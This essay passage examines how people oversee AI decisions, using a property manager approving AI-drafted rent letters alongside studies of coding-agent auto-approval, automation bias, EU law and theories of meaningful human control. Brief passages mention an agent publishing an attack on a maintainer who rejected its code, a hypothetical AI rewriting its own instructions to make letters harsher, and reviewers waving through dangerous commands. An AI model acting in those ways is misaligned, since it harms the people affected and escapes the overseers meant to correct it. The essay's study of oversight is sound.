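A trial with 70 American doctors suggests the opposite. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave the doctors diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with theirs. Doctors who consulted the AI from the start averaged 85%, and those who first worked alone averaged 82% after seeing its opinion, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on just the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did clearly better.

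| Who took part and what the researchers measured | Person judged first | AI's view came first |
|---|---|---|
| Veterinary radiologists: agreed with an AI flag | 65% | 71% |
| Trainee teachers: copied bad advice completely | 26% | 47% |
| Trainee teachers: right answer with good advice | 65% | 66% |
| Doctors: average score on cases | 82% | 85% |

These results are compatible if judging first mainly protects people from bad advice. Everett's AI scored at least as well alone as doctors did with its help, so there was less bad advice to protect them from. Its second opinions may also not have been independent of the doctors' answers. Everett and colleagues saw signs in the transcripts that those answers had influenced the AI's assessment, although they had instructed it to analyse the case first.

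Maya can't know in advance on which mornings the AI will be wrong. Before showing her the letter, the software could list the arrears and ask what she wants to do about flat 6. She might then remember the heating, and she would have her own answer to compare with the letter. But she might also stick to her first idea even when the AI's was better, as the radiologists in Fogliato's study may have done.

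Order also affects judgements that are less formal. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary had a stronger effect on people's attitudes and their intention to buy when it came before other users' reviews than when it came after. The users' reviews had about the same effect in either position.

An AI that suggests text as someone types can take the first step many times in a single paragraph. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just used an assistant with a built-in bias for or against social media, and analysed 1,291 sessions from Jakesch's earlier experiment with similar software. A suggestion appeared whenever the writer paused for a second or two. One writer complained, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because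 they "weren't wrong". The more often the assistant's suggestions mentioned a topic, the more people wrote about it, even in the sentences they typed themselves.

The people interviewed still felt in control because they could always edit the text. But they often accepted a sentence only because they had no objection to it. That is a much weaker test than asking what they most wanted to write, and Maya could judge the letter by it without noticing the difference. The assistant ran on a long-obsolete model from the GPT-3 family. Better models might produce more useful suggestions, but they might also be harder to object to.

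Jakesch's follow-up survey suggested that the influence can outlast the writing. A 2026 paper in *Science Advances* found the same shift in attitudes in two experiments with 2,582 participants, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* One possible remedy is to shorten each suggestion. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends a limit of about one sentence, because long completions can turn a writer into someone who only approves. Maya's card goes far beyond that limit by offering a finished letter.

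### Falling approval among users of coding agents

The best data on how people approve AI actions at work come from the AI company Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers its coding agent, Claude Code. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions.

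Anthropic favours the reading that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch the work and intervene when necessary. Alternatively, these users may have tired of clicking yes and stopped supervising the agent. Anthropic's main evidence for its reading is that interruptions also became more common with experience. New users stopped Claude in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.

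That evidence is weaker than it looks. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing permission, but a user with automatic approval has to interrupt the agent to stop it, so interruptions could rise even if people paid no more attention than before. Also, not every interruption is oversight. The most common reason was to correct Claude or supply missing technical information (32%), but in 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone. Finally, the analysis covered only accounts opened since September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the following February was an unusually heavy user and may have worked differently from the start.

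It is also unclear how much people gave up when they stopped approving each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the actions were probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. A better test is how reviewers respond to a dangerous request. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

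The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most of its product's requests for permission with an automated check. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" but wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims. Even if the true detection rate is two or three times the measured rate, most people would still be approving dangerous commands and would lose little real oversight by switching to automatic approval.

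Users behaved very differently when Claude presented a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Some of these rejections were probably requests for small changes, but they suggest that people were reading the plans. Plans come up less often than requests to run a command, and their purpose and the alternatives are easier to see. Maya might decide more by reviewing the AI's plan for all the late payers once a month than by clicking to approve every letter.

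Watching and intervening also suits programming better than it suits Maya's job, because programmers can usually undo a bad change. In a separate sample from its business customers, Anthropic classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Maya's letters are irreversible in the same way, since a tenant may have read one before she sees something wrong in it.

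### An illustration of review load

The testers got worse as requests accumulated. Speed creates a similar problem. Suppose Maya's employer puts her in charge of approving letters for all its buildings, and the AI proposes 240 a day. In eight hours without a break, she can spend two minutes on each. The company then expands, and the AI proposes 2,400 a day, which leaves her twelve seconds for each. Assume that 5% of the letters are wrong in both cases, and that her chance of catching a wrong one falls from 80% to 30%.

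wrong letters sent = letters proposed × share that are wrong × share of those she misses

| | 240 letters a day | 2,400 letters a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each letter | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Wrong letters proposed | 12 | 120 |
| Wrong letters she catches | 9.6 | 36 |
| Wrong letters sent | 2.4 | 84 |

The number of letters has risen tenfold, but the number of wrong letters that go out has risen 35-fold. If Maya could still catch 80% of the wrong letters, only 24 a day would get through, so most of the damage comes from the loss of attention. To get back to 2.4 wrong letters a day at the higher speed, the AI could make a mistake in only about one letter in 700, instead of one in 20.

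The detection rates are invented, and the example ignores good letters that she wrongly stops. But both arrangements would satisfy a rule that a human must approve every letter, and her employer's log would look at least as good, since it would show her stopping 36 bad letters a day, up from about 10.

It might be better for Maya to skip most of the letters. Suppose the software could pick out the 240 letters most likely to be wrong, and these included 90% of the mistakes. If she spent two minutes on each and caught 80% of the wrong ones, about 34 wrong letters would go out instead of 84. She would be deciding about each of those 240 letters, but for the other 2,160 she would have decided only to trust the software's sorting.

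### People who ask the AI to decide

Some people hand over decisions even when they could take as long as they like. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them. On a separate sample, the models' ratings were nearly always within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale from none to severe.

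They looked for three kinds of risk:

- The AI could distort what the user believes, for example by confirming a delusion.
- The user could hand over moral judgements, for example by asking the AI whether they are a good person.
- The user could hand over actions that depend on their values, for example by asking what to write to a partner and sending the reply unchanged.

*Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a post about the study, defines "severe" as the AI shaping someone's beliefs, values or actions to an extent that fundamentally compromises their own judgement. Each of the three occurred at this level in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Distorted belief was the most common, at 0.076%. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

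These are mostly rates of risk, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018% of conversations (about 270 of the 1.5 million) that people had acted against their own values. They regard this as a minimum, since many people would not come back to tell the AI they regretted its advice. Some who had sent messages drafted by the AI did come back, and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

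Those users took the first step by asking for the message. They could have refused it, and they pressed send. Judged only by who started the process, their messages look more like their own acts than Maya's letter does in case 3. But many of them seem to have asked what to do without comparing the answer with anything they wanted. Maya never asked for her letter, but she could decide more than they did if she reads it and thinks about flat 6 before clicking yes.

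People can still be making a decision when they ask for advice, or even when they follow it. The study deliberately doesn't count deference as harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors. The test is whether the result fits the person's values, but users may judge this poorly at the time. They gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, so approval ratings can't show whether people were still making their own decisions.

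### When a score counts as the decision

Courts seldom have evidence of what someone was thinking when they approved an AI's proposal, but they can look at how closely the result followed the AI's output. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve each result. In April 2023, a Dutch appeal court rejected such a defence from Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after software flagged them for fraud. The court held that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part.

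In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice went further in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and the company explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

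The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It read "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. It was also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not owe the applicant the explanation that the regulation requires for automated decisions, and the lender would owe one but would probably not know how the score worked.

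The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly", so national courts have to examine how lenders use scores in practice. A later ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used their data to reach its result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs that secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

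Under the SCHUFA test, a score can legally count as a decision even when the person who follows it also makes a real decision. A loan officer, for example, could study every file for an hour and still follow the score nearly every time because it seemed to be the best evidence.

An ordinary rent reminder probably has too little effect on a tenant for the rule to apply, but ending a tenancy is different. Suppose the software that ranks Maya's tenants by risk is used in an EU country, and her employer refuses to renew the lease of almost everyone whose name appears in red. Under the Court's reasoning, the ranking itself could be the decision, and the company that produces it could owe the tenants an explanation. Maya could still owe them an explanation too, because she clicked yes.

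## What meaningful human control requires

Maya can't decide much about a letter in twelve seconds, but she might still control the letters that go out under her name. A café owner controls what her kitchen serves without inspecting each plate, as long as the cooks follow the menu and change a dish when she asks. By contrast, a train passenger sitting next to the emergency brake can stop the train at any moment but has no say in where it goes.

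Philosophers and engineers use the term "meaningful human control" for control that keeps some human morally responsible for what a system does. If Maya has such control, it matters less that an AI noticed the arrears or sent the letter while she was asleep.

### A term from the debate on weapons

The term "meaningful human control" comes from arguments about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, choose and attack targets without further human action. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) credits Article 36, a British campaign group, with making the term prominent through a series of papers from 2013 onwards. The group wanted international law to require meaningful human control over every individual attack. The word "meaningful" excludes cases where a soldier presses a button whenever a computer indicates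 a target, without understanding what is happening.

Many governments preferred the term "meaningful human control" to proposals for a ban because it left room for weapons with some autonomous functions, people without technical training could understand it, and nobody had to define autonomy first. But it left open what control consists of, and *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes long discussions with little progress towards applying it. Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons only on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.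 The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda argued that commanders can keep control without this if they follow a proper targeting procedure when they choose where and how to use the weapon. In case 4, the AI sends reminders overnight under Maya's standing permission. She loses control by Asaro's standard but may keep it by Roorda's.

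In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) agree with Roorda that control does not have to be close in time to the result, but they doubt that following existing procedures is enough. A general would have to judge, among other things, how accurate the weapon is, whether civilians might be nearby, whether the enemy could tamper with the weapon's software and whether staff could switch it off in time. Requiring generals to understand all this does not ensure that they do.

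### Control over one's own actions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their account of control from a theory of ordinary human action. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. This requires that the mechanism behind the action, meaning the process of thought or habit that produced it, responds to reasons and is the person's own.

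A mechanism responds to reasons if it would recognise strong reasons to act differently in a wide range of circumstances, and would act on them in at least some. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see an injured neighbour in the street and recognise that they ought to help, but be unable to leave the house because of their fear.

A mechanism is a person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. This requires them to see, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them for those effects. If Maya tosses a coin to decide which tenant to write to, she can't blame the coin for the result, because she knowingly chose to rely on it. Brainwashing is different because the victim may reason well, but from values somebody else implanted.

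Guidance control does not require that the person could have produced a different result. In one of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, a learner turns right in a car with dual controls. The instructor would have steered right if the learner had tried anything else, but did not have to intervene. The car would have turned right either way, yet the learner guided it. Likewise, Maya could guide a letter even if her employer would have sent the same one without her.

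### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory by treating an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. They turn the requirement to respond to reasons into a condition called tracking and the requirement of ownership into one called tracing, and they consider both necessary for meaningful human control.

Tracking borrows from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan sees Federer about to beat Nadal in the Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. Rain interrupts play, and the broadcaster shows the end of the previous year's final, which Federer also won. The fan returns, sees Federer win the old final and turns off the television. Federer then wins the real match too. The fan's belief is true and seems well founded, but the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. For Nozick, the fan doesn't know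 who won, because the belief doesn't track the facts.

A system tracks human reasons if its behaviour follows them in a similar way. In simplified form, there are two tests:

- If there were a strong moral reason against an action, the system would not do it.
- If that reason disappeared and there were good reason to act, the system would act.

The system also has to detect the facts those reasons depend on. Even if a letter-writing AI is designed to spare tenants in hospital, it can't do so without a way to find out who is there.

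A good record does not prove that a system tracks the right things. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well until it was tested on a husky in the snow. Similarly, Maya's software could write courteous letters for a year but stop being courteous once a tenant ignored three of them.

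Tracing starts from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because they chose to drink earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to several people and machines. For example, an airline pilot relies on a collision-avoidance system in an emergency, and has a duty to check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do. But the pilot also has to trust engineers and inspectors. If the pilot checked everything they reasonably could, responsibility for a crash may trace back to someone who built or maintained the system.

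The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects. Designers therefore have a duty to make this understanding possible for users.

At least one person must meet both parts of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although everyone means well, nobody satisfies the condition, which leaves the responsibility gap that meaningful human control is supposed to prevent.

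### Whether Maya controls her five letters

To apply tracking to Maya's letters, we ask what would happen if the circumstances were different. Suppose the tenant in flat 6 is withholding rent because his heating has been broken since October. That is a reason to repair the heating before pressing him for money, or at least to mention the problem in the letter.

In case 1, Maya writes the prompt and reads the draft. If she knows about the heating, she can change the letter or not send it, so the letter tracks this reason through her. But if she has only a list of debts that leaves out repairs, she would write the same prompt whether the tenant had a grievance or had spent the money. She still takes the first step and reads every word, but the most important fact about the tenant doesn't affect the letter.

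Tracing may fail in this version too. The developer knows the list omits repairs but expects managers to check them elsewhere. Maya knows she is responsible for the letters but believes the list covers everything relevant. But if she could easily have discovered the omission, she satisfies the condition, because it requires only that she be in a position to understand.

In case 2, she gives only a goal and skims past the letter's threat about the tenant's reference. The letter reflects her wish to collect the rent but not her wish to be decent about it, because her own reading was the only safeguard, so tracking fails. Tracing succeeds, because she could have read the sentence and knew the tenant would hold her responsible for it.

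In Case 3, control depends on how Maya treats the card that proposes a letter. If she thinks about each tenant before clicking yes, her judgement is part of the mechanism. If she would click yes to anything, she adds no responsiveness, and the letter tracks only what the AI can detect. Control is then the same as if the AI sent the letter without asking.

Case 4 has no human action on the day, but it can do better than case 3. The reminders respond to tenants' payments and to any change in Maya's policy. The AI still misses the broken heating unless her policy covers it. She could have it skip any flat with an open repair request and handle those tenants herself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest giving self-driving cars their own lanes if they can't cope safely with cyclists. A system that can't respond to a reason may still be under control if people keep it away from situations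 where that reason arises.

In case 5, once the AI has replaced "courteous" with "firm", Maya's wish for courtesy no longer affects what it writes. Whether tracing also fails depends on how the AI got permission to edit its instructions. If Maya turned on editing after reading a clear warning, responsibility traces back to that choice, much as it does for the drunk driver. If the developer turned editing on by default and assumed that customers would turn it off, and Maya had no way of knowing that the instructions could change, she is like the commanders who overestimated their weapon.

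| Case | Does the letter follow the relevant reasons? | Who satisfies tracing? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, for what Maya knows | Maya, unless the software hides what it leaves out |
| 2 | For the rent, but not for courtesy | Maya, who could have read the draft |
| 3 | Only as far as she or the AI considers them | Maya, if she can find out what the AI overlooks |
| 4 | Yes, for what her policy covers | Maya |
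| 5 | Not for courtesy | Maya if she knowingly allowed editing; otherwise perhaps nobody |

Both conditions come in degrees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a hospital robot should respond to signs of distress more reliably than a shop robot. By the same reasoning, software that can end a tenancy should respond to many more facts than software that sends reminders.

### Near and distant reasons

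The tracking condition requires that the reasons be human but does not specify whose they must be. A system could track the reasons of its designer or of lawmakers and ignore some of its user's. This is often sensible. For example, a self-driving car should obey the speed limit even if its passenger is late. But it creates a difficulty in case 5, because Maya's employer might welcome firmer letters. The AI would then track the employer's reasons while ignoring Maya's.

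Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio (2020) placed reasons on a scale from near to distant. A driver's nearest reason for steering right may be to leave the motorway, while more distant reasons may be to get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. Near reasons tend to be simpler and closer in time to the action. Calvert explains that the scale also links reasons to the people who hold them, with a driver supplying near reasons and society supplying distant values and norms.

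On this scale, Maya's near reason is to remind a tenant about June's rent, and a more distant one is to keep good tenants for years. An AI that acts only on the near reason might collect the rent but lose the tenant soon after. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio want systems to respond to reasons at every distance, but the scale can't determine which should take priority when they conflict, so somebody has to decide whether courtesy matters more than prompt payment.

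Engineers have begun to measure control along these lines. Calvert describes a method that examines the driver, the vehicle and the surrounding traffic, and scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. A low score could reveal that a driver needs training, but the method could not show that the system serves the right values, because people have to choose those values before anyone can measure how well the system follows them.

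### Reasons people have and reasons they think they have

Veluwenkamp (2022) found that the word "reasons" is ambiguous. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, usually a combination of belief and desire. Someone who wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella, but no normative reason.

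The difference would matter to Maya if a bank recorded a tenant's payment late. She would believe that he owed money, which would motivate her to send a reminder. The fact that he had paid would be a normative reason not to. Software would send the reminder if it tracked her beliefs, but not if it tracked the facts.

Writers on meaningful human control often define reasons as intentions or plans, which are closer to motivating reasons than to normative ones. Veluwenkamp argues that the theory can't use this definition and still draw support from Fischer and Ravizza. A drug addict with an irresistible craving responds to motivating reasons, since the addict wants a high and believes the drug will provide one, but can't respond to the normative reason to stop. So if addicts lack control because they can't respond to reasons, those reasons must be normative.

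This creates a new problem, because on many moral theories normative reasons don't belong to anyone in particular. A classical utilitarian thinks everyone has the same moral reason to produce as much happiness as possible. If a threatening letter would terrify a family for no benefit, then Maya, her employer and the developer all have the same reason not to send it. We therefore can't work out which of the three is in control from the fact that the AI tracks that reason.

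Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses to this problem. Defenders of the theory could deny that reasons are shared in this way, but they would then disagree with many moral philosophers. They could go back to motivating reasons and find new support for the theory. Or they could stop using tracking to work out who is responsible and use only tracing for that, which is the option he prefers.

That seems the best choice for Maya's letters. Tracking would help judge whether the software treats tenants as it should, and tracing would identify who has to answer for it. It also helps with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's case of a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. They hold that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it serves the commander's bad reasons. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the weapon fails to track the reasons against the attack,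 yet the commander is plainly responsible. Tracing gives that result directly, because the commander understood both the weapon and the blame that would follow.

### Systems that nobody fully understands

If meaningful human control has to rely more on tracing, it matters whether anyone can meet the tracing condition. Abbink and colleagues point out that many AI systems are hard for even their designers to understand completely. If no one can explain why a model wrote a particular sentence, perhaps no one can meet that condition.

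The condition requires an understanding of what the system can do and what effects it might have, but not of how it works inside. Doctors could responsibly prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain because they knew a good deal about its effects.

Language models fit this comparison only partly, because people keep discovering new things the models do. The volunteer who rejected an agent's code for matplotlib probably did not expect the agent to publish an attack on him. Testing can reduce such surprises, but a model that can write anything has more possible effects than anyone can test.

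A better answer may be to limit the effects instead of trying to predict them. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini call one version of this "boxed autonomy", in which a weapon can operate only within limits people have set. If Maya's software can only choose among three letters she has approved, she knows the worst it can send, even if she doesn't understand how the model chooses. She knows much less if it writes freely and can edit its own instructions. On this approach, whether anyone satisfies tracing depends as much on the system's permissions as on how well people understand the model.

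One person may still understand the system while another feels responsible for it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tries to prevent a similar split inside the companies that develop models. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must allocate four responsibilities for serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and information. This gives the same people both knowledge and responsibility, as tracing requires. But the allocation covers only the developer's own organisation, and a threatening letter to flat 6 is a much smaller harm than the large-scale risks the code addresses.

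### Turning the conditions into designs

A software company could accept everything so far and still not know what to build. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed four properties that designers can work towards, using self-driving cars and AI-based hiring as examples:

- People explicitly define the morally sensitive situations in which the system may operate, and it stays within them.
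- The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task, of each other and of their surroundings.
- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect what the AI does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Defining the permitted situations makes tracking more practical, because designers have to specify in advance where the system's judgement is good enough. Maya's software might handle a first missed payment but leave illness, disputes and repairs to her. Compatible pictures would keep her from thinking "late" means that a tenant hasn't paid when the software uses it to mean that the bank hasn't recorded a payment.

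The requirement to match responsibility with ability and authority covers cases that tracing misses. Maya might understand the software perfectly and know that tenants will blame her, but have no permission to change its settings. She would satisfy the wording of the tracing condition without being able to do much. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for this kind of position, in which a person absorbs the blame for a system they could hardly control.

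These properties are easiest to apply to one system with a few people around it. Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* covers long chains in which a person instructs an agent that instructs further agents. It proposes that an agent delegating a task should pass on only the permissions the task needs. In Maya's office, the agent that checks a letter's tone could read the draft but not send it or edit the standing instructions. A permanent record would show what each agent delegated and to which other agent. At certain points, an agent would have to stop and ask a person for fresh authority, unless it could take on full liability for everything further down the chain.

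The framework also links supervision to how easily people can undo an action, so sending an email requires stricter limits than drafting one. For the same reason, the framework recommends "cognitive friction" only where the stakes or the uncertainty are high. Software might send routine reminders without interrupting Maya but ask her to write a reason before sending one that mentions court. If it asked her to justify every reminder, she would soon type the same reason each time.

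The framework proposes giving people some tasks that AI could do well, so that they keep their skills. If Maya never writes to a tenant in difficulty, she may gradually lose the ability to recognise a bad letter, even though she still has the authority to stop it. The practice takes time, and the person who benefits from it may not be the one who gives up that time. The whole framework is a design proposal, and nobody has yet shown that organisations using it keep better control than others.

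### Loosening supervision in stages

A pilot in Utah shows how an organisation might move from approving every action to overseeing a policy. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that since 5 October the state has allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

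The physician's control changes with each stage. When approving prescriptions in advance, the physician can stop a bad one from reaching the patient. When reviewing them afterwards, the physician can only correct mistakes, and the patient may already have used the cream. Reviewing a weekly sample mainly shows the physician how well the AI is doing overall. The short list of treatments limits the possible harm at every stage, so it may protect patients more than the later reviews do.

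If the physician finds no mistakes in n cases, the true error rate is probably below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A perfect record with 100 patients would therefore be consistent with an error rate of up to 3%, and one with 500 patients with a rate of up to 0.6%. This assumes that the physician would notice every mistake and that later patients resemble the earlier ones.

Sampling detects new problems slowly. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week, and a software update raises the error rate to 2%. The chance that a week's sample includes at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Over four weeks, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 80%, but by then the AI may have written many other prescriptions that nobody checked.

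Maya could supervise her reminders in the same way, by approving the first 100, reading the next 400 after they go out and then checking a few each week. This would give her better grounds for trusting the AI than a year without complaints. But she would have to start again whenever the AI's instructions changed, because she could learn little from the first 500 reminders about an AI that had since switched to a firm tone.

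### What European law asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them for effective human oversight. An overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for signs of trouble, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

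Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each result, so a weekly sample like Utah's could comply. A stop button alone is not enough, because an overseer who can't interpret the output won't know when to press it. The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Software that ranks tenants by their risk of not paying might fall into this category, but an ordinary rent reminder would not.

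None of these duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI that is part of products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The EU's advisers have warned against weakening such rules. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November 2026 by the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and the European Group on Ethics, argues that traditional safeguards no longer suffice. The two groups would let lower-risk uses of AI develop faster, but want stronger testing and human oversight for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems without relying on the companies that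 make them. That would help with tracing, since an overseer who knows only what the developer chose to disclose may misjudge what the system can do.

DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) examines whose agency the advisers mean. Its example is a housing clerk who oversees software that ranks applicants. She may move any name on the list, but she has forty minutes for two hundred names, or twelve seconds each, and can't see what the ranking left out. Even with more time, the applicants would have no way to tell her what the software had missed.

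This exposes a weakness in theories of control as well as in the statement. The tenant in flat 6 neither designs nor uses Maya's software, so he has no role under tracing. Tracking may require the software to respond to reasons that concern him, but somebody else decides which ones. If the letter included a phone number for someone with the authority to withdraw it, he would have some influence, and Maya would also find out about the heating.

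### Handing decisions over altogether

Leaders of AI companies have argued publicly about whether people should ever give up such authority. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

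Amodei called the suggestion that he wants people to surrender their free will "absurd" and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The argument for handing over some decisions to AI is serious. Abbink and colleagues warn against overrating human control, and note that a self-driving car can't get drunk. If an AI made fewer fatal mistakes than doctors did, more patients would die if we insisted that doctors decide. This argument is strongest where people agree on what counts as a mistake, as they mostly do about car crashes, and weaker where they disagree about the goal. For example, a safety record couldn't show how a city should divide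 its money between schools and housing.

Tracking and tracing help explain why Amodei's distinction matters. A driverless taxi can respond to the passenger's choice of destination and to society's traffic laws, and engineers and regulators can learn enough about it to answer for it. A superintelligent AI that governed a country might respond to moral reasons better than any parliament, which would satisfy Veluwenkamp's version of tracking. But if no human could understand its abilities, nobody would satisfy tracing, and people might be governed well by a system they didn't control. Someone who cares only about good results could accept that. Wang and Altman's position makes more sense if being able to choose and correct one's own government is valuable in itself, or if people can't be sure in advance that the results will be good.

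Many decisions lie between driving a car and governing a country. Software that decides which of Maya's tenants may renew their leases completes a task for her employer but also governs an important part of the tenants' lives. Her employer could switch it off at any time and go back to deciding each case in person, but that would do little for a tenant whose flat another family had already moved into.

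## Whether AI leaves harms for which nobody is responsible

The tenant who lost his flat will want to know who did this to him. Maya tells him that she only passed on the software's recommendation. Her employer says the software had passed every test, and the developer says the software learned to rank tenants from the employer's own records. These may be excuses, but all three may also have taken reasonable care, in which case it is hard to say whom he should blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone seemingly ought to be responsible, though nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

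### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that when a manual describes how an ordinary machine will behave, someone who uses the machine as described takes over control of it and responsibility for the results. If a candle in normal use burns a house down, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Software that keeps learning after it is sold does not fit this arrangement, because neither the user nor the manufacturer can know what it will do. Matthias imagines lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the wait, and the programmers did not necessarily do poor work, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

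Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made the problem harder to dismiss with the case of an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because it malfunctioned or misidentified them. Sparrow argues that the programmers are not responsible, since they may have warned the buyer about the aircraft's limits. He also argues that the more the aircraft learns from its own experience, the less its choices are theirs, just as parents do not answer for what their adult children do. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose the target, and putting the aircraft itself on trial seems absurd.

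The argument that both of them make can be set out in four lines:

1. Someone ought to be responsible for the harm.
2. No human had the control and knowledge that responsibility requires.
3. The AI cannot be responsible.
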